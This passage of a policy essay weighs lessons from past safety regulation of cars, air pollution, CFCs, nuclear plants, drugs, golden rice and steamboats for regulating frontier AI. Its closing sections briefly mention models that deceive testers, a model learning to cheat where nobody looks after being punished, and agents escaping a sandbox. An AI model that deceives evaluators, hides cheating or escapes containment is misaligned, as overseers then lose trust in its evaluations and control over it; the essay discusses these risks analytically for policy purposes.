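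In an interview with the *Chicago Booth Review*, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". He still defends the theory and says that his critics dispute only the size of the effect. He seems to be right about that, but the size matters, because an offset would be a reason to drop a rule only if it used up nearly all of the benefit. The evidence on seat belts suggests an offset much closer to a tenth of the benefit, which is a reason to adjust the forecast.

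### From design rules to recalls

Carmakers could also challenge the rules in court. The 1966 act gave anyone a new standard would harm 60 days to seek judicial review. In 1972 a federal appeals court reviewed a rule on automatic restraints, such as airbags. The judges agreed that the agency could demand technology that manufacturers had not yet perfected. But they rejected the rule's crash test because the act required objective standards, and the agency had not specified the dummy precisely enough for every laboratory to get the same result.

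Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, argue that such defeats changed what NHTSA did. Judges who were sceptical of rules about future cars were willing to make a company repair a defective car already on the road. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing new standards and was ordering recalls instead. A divided Congress and presidents who disliked regulation pushed it in the same direction.

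Recalls are a poor substitute for safety standards. A recall can fix a defective brake, but it does nothing about a car that works as designed and still fails to protect its driver in a crash. Mashaw and Harfst say recalls have had no demonstrable effect on overall safety, though in some recent years the agency has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new.

NHTSA began writing more rules again around 2000, but most required equipment that manufacturers were already installing, so companies had little reason to sue. One example was electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The rules probably also achieved less, since much of the equipment would have spread anyway. Mashaw and Harfst think the long deference to industry over airbags may have led to deaths. The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed their account, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2013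 that the data did not support the supposed slump in rules and surge in recalls.

If Mashaw and Harfst are even partly right, regulators used the safety act of 1966 more boldly in its first eight years than in the forty that followed, although Congress hardly weakened the act's central powers. A regulator's ability to defend its technical standards in court therefore matters as much as the legislature's authorisation of them.

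### A deadline that nobody knew how to meet

Congress was more demanding about exhaust fumes. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. No manufacturer had a production car that could meet these limits. Legislators based the figure on how clean the air had to be to protect people's health, and left the engineering to the companies.

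Enforcement was also tougher than under the safety act. A manufacturer needed prior approval to sell a model, in the form of a certificate from the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and could be fined up to $10,000 for each car sold without one.

The car companies said they couldn't meet the original 1975 emission limits in time. The law allowed a single one-year extension, which the EPA refused in 1972 and then granted in 1973, after a federal court ordered it to reconsider. The EPA set interim limits for 1975, and most American manufacturers met them with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns much of the pollution into carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen. Honda redesigned its engine and met the original limits without a converter.

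Congress then postponed the full standards more than once, partly because of the oil crisis. New cars met the hydrocarbon limit in 1980, and most met the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, and the original figure did not return until the mid-1990s.

The law failed to meet its deadlines, but it greatly reduced pollution from new cars. The EPA says they are now about 99% cleaner than 1970 models for the common pollutants. Manufacturers would probably have developed some of this technology without a law, but hardly on that scale, because cleaner air is an externality. A buyer who pays for a catalytic converter gets almost none of the benefit, which goes to everyone else in the city.

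The law also reduced Americans' exposure to lead, though this was not its main aim. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so the EPA required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, and it separately limited the lead in other petrol. Average blood lead levels in Americans fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because of other changes, such as the end of lead solder in food cans.

### What clean air is worth, and who paid for it

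The 1970 act also covered factories and power stations. The EPA set national limits on common pollutants in the air, and states had to impose stricter rules on polluters in places that exceeded those limits. Total emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy nearly quadrupled.

In *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act from 1990 to 2020* (2011), the EPA estimated that by 2020 Congress's 1990 amendments to the act would cost about $65 billion a year and bring benefits of about $2 trillion a year, roughly 30 times as much. An earlier EPA study of 1970 to 1990 found an even higher ratio of benefits to costs.

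About 85% of the estimated $2 trillion benefit comes from preventing early deaths. The EPA expected the amendments to prevent about 230,000 of them in 2020 by reducing fine particles, which are small enough to pass deep into the lungs. It valued those lives at about $1.7 trillion, or some $7.4 million each. If the link between particles and death is weaker than the agency believed, or if people would pay less to avoid the risk, most of the $2 trillion disappears. The EPA's own low estimate put benefits at only about three times costs.

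The conclusion can survive a large error, however. To cover their cost, the amendments had to prevent

$65 billion ÷ $7.4 million ≈ 8,800 deaths a year

That is less than 4% of the EPA's estimate. Many of the people saved were old or ill and may have gained only a few years, so a critic might value each death avoided at $1 million. The amendments would then have to prevent 65,000 deaths a year, still well below the EPA's 230,000.

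Independent evidence on the deaths is mixed. *The Clean Air Act of 1970 and Adult Mortality* (Chay, Dobkin and Greenstone, 2003) compared counties that had to clean up their air with counties that did not. The air improved much more in the first group, but adult deaths hardly differed. Chay and Greenstone used the same approach for babies and found that a 1% fall in particles reduced infant deaths by about 0.5%. The adult study casts real doubt on the EPA's number, but it covered only a few years, and long exposure probably does much of the damage. Studies that followed large groups of adults for much longer found higher death rates in more polluted cities.

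A total of this kind also can't show that every rule was worth having. One very good rule can hide several bad ones.

The costs fell on polluting manufacturers and some of their workers. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) estimated that the stricter rules lowered the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8%, which cost manufacturers about $21 billion a year, or nearly 9% of their profits. *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (Walker, 2013) followed workers whose plants came under tighter rules after 1990. Over several years, the average worker lost a total of about 20% of their previous annual pay. Almost all of that loss fell on people who lost their jobs and then found worse ones.

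Walker put the total at more than $5.4 billion, a small fraction of even the EPA's low estimate of the benefits. The government could have compensated every one of those workers, and the benefits would still have far exceeded the costs. Mostly it didn't, and laid-off steelworkers had little reason to be comforted that the benefits were 30 times the costs.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits off their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

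Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole, which makes it one of the clearest uses of the precautionary principle. The treaty at first required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But its members could vote to tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covered, without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

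The phase-out was credible because substitutes were coming. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted controls for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit, which would create a market for the more expensive replacements it could make. Electronics companies found that for many jobs they could clean circuit boards with soap and water, or skip the cleaning. The treaty allowed exemptions where no substitute was ready, as with asthma inhalers.

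To deter countries from staying out and selling cheap CFCs to everyone else, the treaty banned its members from trading in CFCs with non-members. A country that refused to join would lose its suppliers and most of its customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a fund that pays the additional cost of switching to substitutes, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Richer countries have put more than $4 billion into the fund. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

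The members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals that the treaty originally set out to control. The United Nations' scientific assessment of 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman and colleagues, 2009) modelled a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In that model, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. This is a worst case, not a forecast, because some countries would surely have cut back before then, but even a much smaller loss would have done great harm.

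The treaty had its failures. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again soon after the discovery. Many of the replacement chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce their use too.

Supporters of prohibition can fairly cite the ban on CFCs, but people tolerated it because they wanted cold food and didn't care whether CFCs kept it cold. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to accept if a safer technology could do most of the same work.

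### How good were the cost forecasts?

Advocates of regulation often repeat a rule of thumb that safety always turns out cheaper than the industry says. Ford's warning and the carmakers' protests over exhaust limits seem to support it, and companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate costs. But governments forecast costs too, and researchers have checked the governments' forecasts against the results.

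Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later findings for 28 rules, most of them American. They counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 25% of the later finding. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

For ordinary rules, American agencies underestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of fitting one filter or removing one tonne of pollution, about as often as they overestimated it. Their bigger mistake was to overestimate how many units there would be. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to spend $1 million each, but only 600 do, because some were already clean and others ignored the rule. The total is $600 million instead of $1 billion. The agency has overestimated the cost by $400 million, but it has probably overestimated the benefits too, so the error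 is less favourable to regulation than it looks.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as taxes on pollution and permits that companies can trade, did better. Their cost per unit was consistently lower than forecast. Companies that could choose their own method found cheaper ones than the forecasters had thought of. In a later study of 61 rules, Harrington (2006) found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, with no clear bias in the ratio between them.

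An official forecast that a rule will cost $1 billion is more likely to be too high than too low, but that alone is no reason to think the rule is a better bargain than it looked. The evidence also comes from small samples of rules that somebody thought worth studying. It covers only direct costs, so it leaves out the loss of products that companies never developed because of a rule.

### The conditions behind the successes

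Successes alone can't prove which conditions caused them, since some failures may have had the same conditions. But the cases of cars, air and the ozone layer have several features in common, and there were problems where one of those features was missing.

In each case officials could measure what they were demanding, such as the grams of carbon monoxide a car emitted per mile or the tonnes of CFCs leaving a factory. NHTSA lost in court when it could not describe its crash dummy well enough. The producers were also few and easy to find. The government could keep their products off the market, which worried them more than a fine.

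Car safety rules applied to every seller, including importers, so no company had to fear losing sales to a rival that ignored them. Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at Ford, Chrysler and General Motors and disliked Nader, told the *New York Times* that safety regulation had set "ground rules where everybody has to do something and nobody has to worry". Frontier AI developers now make the same argument for regulation. The ozone treaty applied the principle to countries by banning trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with those that had not joined.

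Manufacturers also had a way to comply, or were close to one. Seat belts and padded dashboards were familiar by 1966, and chemists had candidates to replace CFCs. The catalytic converter was the least certain of these technologies, but its principle was already known, and the remaining problems were cost, durability and leaded fuel. Nitrogen oxides were harder to control, and that deadline slipped by almost two decades. Legislation can speed up an invention that engineers can already outline, but these cases offer no evidence that it can produce one that nobody knows how to begin, which is how Yudkowsky describes safe superintelligence.

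Finally, regulators had time to correct their mistakes. Each car and factory did a small share of the damage, so a late or badly written rule led to deaths every year but did not endanger the whole country at once, and Congress could extend a deadline and try again. Regulators had less room for error with CFCs because these chemicals stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, and governments restricted them before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole.

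## Where safety regulation cost lives or benefits

The rules on cars and exhaust fumes changed products that people kept using. A rule that keeps a useful technology off the market can do a different kind of harm, because people go without it or use something worse. Opponents of regulation often cite nuclear power, new medicines and genetically modified crops, where they say governments feared one danger so much that they accepted a greater one.

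### Why American nuclear plants became so expensive

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl, because coal smoke kills people every day. Yet American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, largely because of the cost. If regulation made reactors expensive, it contributed to some of the deaths from coal.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) covers 107 American plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although construction normally gets cheaper with practice. In three of four widely built designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

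*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. In many countries, costs rose much more slowly than in the United States, and in some periods they fell. The paper concludes that nuclear technology does not inherently get more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of the same researchers, says American delays and costs jumped after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About a third of the country's reactors were still under construction at the time.

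Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused Lovering and her colleagues of picking favourable data and leaving out interest. Lovering's figures were "overnight" costs, or what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in one night. If a builder borrows at 7% a year and spends the money evenly, interest adds about a fifth to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, and more than half to the cost of one that takes twelve. Overnight costs therefore understate the harm done by any rule that causes delay.

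To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a standard plant into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The researchers also studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They attributed roughly 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and checks that interrupted the work, another 30% to research and redesign, and the remaining 40% or so to other declines in productivity on the building site. In a survey at six plants, for example, a lack of materials and tools accounted for 27% of workers' unproductive time.

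The 30% probably understates the effect of regulation, because the reactor's designer changed the building partly for safety, and frequent new rules can also cause wasted work and low morale. According to an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, most observers also blame regulation for the growth in labour costs. But the containment building made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's direct and indirect costs in the early years, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for the whole plant.

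A government cost database from 1988 listed, among the causes of rising costs, designs that kept changing to meet new requirements and work that crews had to redo. Builders can plan for a strict rule, but a new rule that arrives after the concrete has set may mean tearing some of it out.

### What Germany's phase-out cost

After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half of its operating nuclear plants and planned to close the rest by 2022.

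In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated these costs from hourly records of power plant operations. They used machine learning to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, and compared this with its actual output. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They then estimated how much air pollution the extra coal power caused and how many people it killed.

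The working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. These numbers imply a value of at least $7.6 million per life, close to the EPA's figure for clean air. The version published in 2022 put the cost at only €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so the estimate of 1,100 deaths may also be too high.

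Closing the reactors did remove the risk of an accident. Suppose one would cost €200 billion, which is roughly what the Japanese government expected Fukushima to cost. Even at the low estimate of €3 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident every

€200 billion ÷ €3 billion ≈ 67 years

For Germany's closure of ten reactors by the end of 2017 to be worthwhile, those reactors would have had to average one accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima for every 670 years that a single reactor operated. By 2011 the world had seen two such accidents in more than 14,000 reactor-years, so the German reactors would have had to be about ten times as dangerous as the world average. An accident in such a crowded country might cost much more than Fukushima, but at the world average accident rate it would have to cost about €2 trillion to justify the closures.

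Germany's nuclear phase-out was a ban rather than a safety standard. Its death toll depended on what replaced the reactors, and would have been far lower if Germany had closed its coal plants first.

### Thalidomide and the drugs that never arrived

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with missing or malformed limbs. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe.

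Public horror over thalidomide helped pass the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments to American drug law. Since 1938, companies had been required to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency did not object in time. The amendments required explicit approval and proof that the drug worked. The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, an effective sedative that Kelsey had stopped under the old law.

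New drugs then became scarcer. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) reported that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs based on new chemicals each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated that the benefits patients lost from the missing drugs, after subtracting the price they would have paid, were much larger than the money they saved by no longer buying useless ones. He calculated that the amendments did as much harm as a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

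Peltzman's estimate depends on how often doctors had been prescribing useless drugs. After 1962 the FDA had experts review the medicines it had approved under the old law. By 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective for their claimed uses, some after decades on the market. This is good evidence that doctors did not reliably find out for themselves which drugs worked.

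Drug research was also becoming less productive in Britain, though the decline was smaller than in the United States, so the amendments probably caused only part of the American decline. The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of their value, since many do much the same thing as an existing drug.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, adds a comparison with "off-label" prescribing. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others without proof that it works for those diseases. If patients do reasonably well this way, requiring proof of efficacy may not be worthwhile. But off-label drugs have already passed a safety review and have worked for at least one disease, so their record is weak evidence of how a market without drug approval would perform.

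Comparisons with other countries also show both the risks and the benefits of withholding a drug. The American pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But Britain restricted the drug in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

If a regulator makes a drug approval test harder to pass, it will reject more good drugs, and if it makes the test easier, it will accept more bad ones. The best balance depends on what happens to patients who go without treatment.

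In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) studied 25 of the deadliest diseases and, for each, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. A conventional trial accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that the best chance to accept was about 24% to 28%, roughly ten times the usual level. For prostate cancer, which most patients live with for years, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax.

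A pancreatic cancer patient who wants faster approval and a prostate cancer patient who wants more evidence may therefore both be right. The exact thresholds depend on how the researchers valued side effects and lost years of life, but no plausible values would make one standard right for every disease.

### The argument over golden rice

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists developed a prototype in 1999, but no country allowed farmers to grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021.

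*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates how many years of healthy life India lost by not introducing Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. People can lose healthy years by dying early or by living with an illness or disability. Under cautious assumptions, the rice would have saved about 204,000 healthy years annually, or around 9% of the healthy years India lost to vitamin A deficiency. That comes to 2 million over the decade, or 1.4 million if later years count for slightly less.

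They also tried to explain why the government had waited. They valued each healthy year at just $500, which made immediate approval worth about $2.8 billion after the costs of running the programme. They supposed that the government feared additional costs from approving the rice, such as political trouble or environmental damage, expected to wait ten years to learn whether these fears were justified, and saw a 50% chance that they were unfounded. Waiting would then have made sense only if the government put the additional costs at $1.7 billion or more, equivalent to $199 million a year.

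Wesseler and Zilberman deduced this figure from the delay, not from measurements of anything the government said or did. If anything besides the rice's opponents contributed to the delay, the figure would overstate their influence.

Technical problems also delayed Golden Rice. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016), said the rice had not succeeded in Philippine test plots and that nobody had yet submitted it for approval there. WashU's *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth* reports that after more than 14 years of crossbreeding with local varieties, the best versions still yielded less than the same varieties without the added genes. Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover called the claim that Golden Rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to WashU's *No clear path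 for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). The early version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers did not announce one with about twenty times as much until 2005.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had slowed the breeding. Each insertion of the genes needed its own approval, so developers picked one and crossed it into local varieties. Lighter rules would have let them test many insertions in many varieties at once. This is plausible, but they don't establish how much time it would have saved. If the rice would have been ready by 2010 under lighter rules, regulation delayed it in India by two years rather than ten, and the loss falls from 2 million healthy years of life to about 400,000. That is still a great deal of avoidable blindness and death, provided farmers would have grown the rice and families would have eaten it.

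The law's effect is easier to see in the Philippines. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that an appeals court revoked regulators' permit for the rice in April 2024, citing conflicting scientific views. According to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the court objected to a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects. Nobody can give that certainty about any crop. The article adds that the order was still in force that December while the Supreme Court reviewed it.

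But Philippine law has not suppressed modified crops in general. Farmers there grow modified corn on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, with added iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes such crops. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that opponents have asked the government to suspend that one too.

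### Why a regulator may prefer to wait

An official who approves a harmful drug may have to face identifiable victims, who can hire lawyers and often have good reason to be angry. Delaying a good drug seldom brings such complaints, because the people it would have saved don't know it could have helped them, and their families blame the disease. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that he couldn't find a single congressional investigation into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

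Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people and kill 50, so approving it would save 950 lives on balance. If the public blames the official deciding on the drug for all 50 deaths it causes, but for only 1% of the 1,000 deaths that a refusal causes, the official is blamed for 50 deaths after approving it and 10 after refusing. The official therefore has an incentive to refuse the drug, even though more patients would die.

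Campaigners can add to this pressure. In Wesseler and Zilberman's model, a government gives more weight to a possible harm when it expects to learn soon whether the harm is real, because a short delay then seems to do little damage. Opponents of a product therefore benefit from raising a new fear just before officials decide.

The German phase-out fits the same pattern. People saw the Fukushima accident on television, but nobody can identify the particular people killed by the extra coal smoke. *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, an industry report from World Nuclear News, quotes the researchers describing "relatively limited public understanding" of how much harm air pollution does.

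Fear of blame does not always make regulators too strict. In 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, with a label suggesting that its slow release made abuse less likely, and the drug contributed to an epidemic of addiction. Delay can also have visible victims. AIDS patients in the 1980s knew which drugs they were waiting for and that they might die before getting them. In October 1988 they and their supporters protested at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency gave patients faster access to experimental treatments.

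### Faster approval, and trust

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The median approval time for an ordinary new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster FDA reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. These figures suggest that much of the earlier delay came from a shortage of staff, which Congress could fix without lowering the standard of proof.

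But deadlines can make reviewers rush. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, an agency needs enough staff to meet its deadline without rushing.

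A deadline for officials also doesn't shorten the time companies spend gathering evidence. At the Philippine event that ISAAA describes, one speaker said official evaluations took 35 to 40 working days, while another said the whole safety assessment of a modified crop took 10 to 14 years.

Supporters of regulation also argue that people accept risky technologies because somebody independent has checked them. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. In the September poll, 78% were more worried that approval would come too fast than too slowly. Poll answers are only a rough guide to what people will do, but approving a drug early doesn't help patients who refuse to take it.

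Fukushima is stronger evidence. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant. Weak regulation in Japan therefore helped end nuclear power in Germany. But strict rules do not guarantee trust. Decades of testing have not satisfied opponents of genetically modified crops, and some people may take a long safety review as proof that a product is dangerous.

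### How these rules differed from the successes

Some of the successes also required prior approval, so that requirement does not distinguish them from these cases. The Clean Air Act required it for new car models, and the air improved greatly. Kelsey's power to withhold approval spared thousands of American families from thalidomide.

A more important difference is what people had in place of the restricted product. Drivers could keep driving while cars became safer, and refrigerators worked without CFCs. Germans still needed electricity after the reactors closed, and much of it came from coal. Patients waiting for a good drug often had no other treatment. A regulator is less likely to cause more harm than it prevents if it must consider the harm from delay and from likely substitutes, as well as the harm from the product.

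The successful rules also set targets that companies could measure, whereas no amount of evidence could meet the Philippine court's demand for certainty.

New car standards normally applied to future models, so companies could redesign them before production, but American nuclear builders had to change plants that were already half finished. When an accident reveals a serious danger, regulators may have to require late changes, though each one adds to construction and borrowing costs.

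Congress kept revising its rules on exhaust fumes and drugs as evidence and complaints accumulated. Germany's government could have postponed its nuclear closures, but in 2022 it did so only for the last three reactors, and only by three and a half months.

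## Whether AI resembles the products that were regulated before

The earlier rules that worked best set targets companies could measure, and regulators had time to correct their mistakes. AI regulators may have neither advantage. The table gives rough judgements of how frontier AI compares with four older products.

| | Cars | Polluting plants | Drugs | Steam boilers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
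| Can officials measure the harm? | Yes | Yes | Mostly, through trials | Pressure, yes | Poorly |
| Does it build up or come at once? | Many separate crashes | Builds up | Spread over many patients | At once, but in one place | Either; the worst feared case comes at once |
| Do small failures give warning? | Constantly | Often | Often, but sometimes late | Sometimes | So far, yes |
| How fast does the product change? | Over years | Over decades | A given drug hardly changes | Over years | Over months |
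| How many uses does it have? | Few | Few | A few diseases each | Several | Thousands |
| Does it cross borders? | Through ports | Smoke does | Through customs | By ship | In minutes, as a file |

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, nobody knows its effects well enough to write good rules. By the time the effects are clear, many people depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

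AI has already shown both halves of the dilemma. Hibbard wrote a rule in 2003 and abandoned its central idea within about a year. Two decades later, developers have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so any rule that would slow them down has rich opponents.

The law professor Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that the dilemma is real but often manageable. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of engine may still burn fuel and emit carbon monoxide, whose effects chemists already know. Nobody could calculate the chance of a rare disaster in nuclear power or aviation, but competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities and hardly anyone opposed strict control. Engineers could therefore add layers of backup without knowing exactly which failure to expect.

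Governments have struggled more when the harm worked in a new way, as with smog and the ozone layer, or when it depended on how people used a very general tool. Parson also thinks it is hard to regulate a loose collection of technologies that the public treats as one thing, and his examples include AI.

Frontier AI belongs partly in each group. Existing fraud law covers a chatbot that helps a swindler, but a model that deceives its testers would be something new. Frontier models resemble nuclear reactors in that developers train them at a few large sites, but unlike a reactor, a model can be stolen by copying it. There is also no general agreement that strict control is necessary.

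Parson adds that late rules count as a success only if natural systems can tolerate the delay without suddenly collapsing. Late rules on cars and exhaust fumes still saved lives, but if the harm comes all at once, a rule adopted even a day afterward can't prevent it.

Small failures can ease the dilemma by revealing a danger early. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends American aviation's system for sharing incident reports. Companies send the reports to Mitre, a nonprofit research organisation, which circulates them without names, so a company can admit a mistake without identifying itself to competitors or regulators. Goodwill alone is less effective. Many businesses joined a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, but an official review in 2020 found that few had shared anything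 useful.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind, but AI warnings may become harder to interpret. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer punishes a model whenever it catches the model cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat where nobody looks, and the number of reported incidents would fall in both cases.

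### How steamboat law improved

Getting a safety law right can take a long time, as it did with American steamboats. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and about 150 of the 260 to 280 people aboard died or went missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, follows the law through two major revisions.

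Ignorance of why boilers exploded was only part of the problem. In the 1830s the federal government had paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the causes. Its experiments discredited a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen, and drew attention to excess pressure, low water and weak materials. The historian John Burke recounts this history in his 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*.

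The law of 1838 used little of this knowledge. It required an inspector to certify that a boiler was safe but did not define "safe", so one inspector could pass a boat that another would have refused. It also required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats without specifying how many. Local judges, who knew little about boilers, chose the inspectors, and many people who did know about boilers were disqualified because they had money in the business.

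In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* was wrecked while racing another steamboat on the Hudson. It was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much more specific law 33 days later. It listed the materials builders could use for boilers, limited the pressure, and required licences for pilots and engineers. It also required a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure. A weak boiler leaks or cracks rather than exploding, because compressed water stores far less energy than steam.

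Travel became safer, but local officials still carried out the inspections, and some were lax or corrupt. In 1865 a badly repaired boiler exploded on the *Sultana*, which was carrying more than 2,400 people, far above its limit. By the article's estimate, more than 1,700 died. In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, which could write safety rules, inspect boats, license officers, limit passenger numbers and investigate accidents.

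*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* says steamboat safety needed no massive reform after that, which is too generous. In 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York's East River, and about 1,000 people died, many of them after relying on rotten life preservers. A federal inspector had passed the boat weeks before. Specific rules enforced by a national agency are a great improvement on a vague duty applied by local judges, but they still depend on inspectors checking the equipment properly.

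### What can a rule for AI test?

A hydrostatic test safely puts more strain on a boiler than the boiler will meet in service. AI has no equivalent test. The closest is a test in a sandbox, which may not be safe, since OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

An exhaust meter has a different advantage, because it measures the harmful gas itself. Companies can still cheat, as Volkswagen did by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions only while the test ran. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with instruments attached, and the EPA later said that nitrogen oxide emissions had reached up to 40 times the legal limit. The cheating worked for years, but when researchers checked the cars, everybody agreed on what to measure.

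Most AI evaluations measure what a model can do, which is more like measuring a car's horsepower than its exhaust. A weak model with access to a sensitive computer system may do more harm than a very capable model without it. Ability still matters, because a model that can't find software flaws can't exploit them, but it too has become hard to measure.

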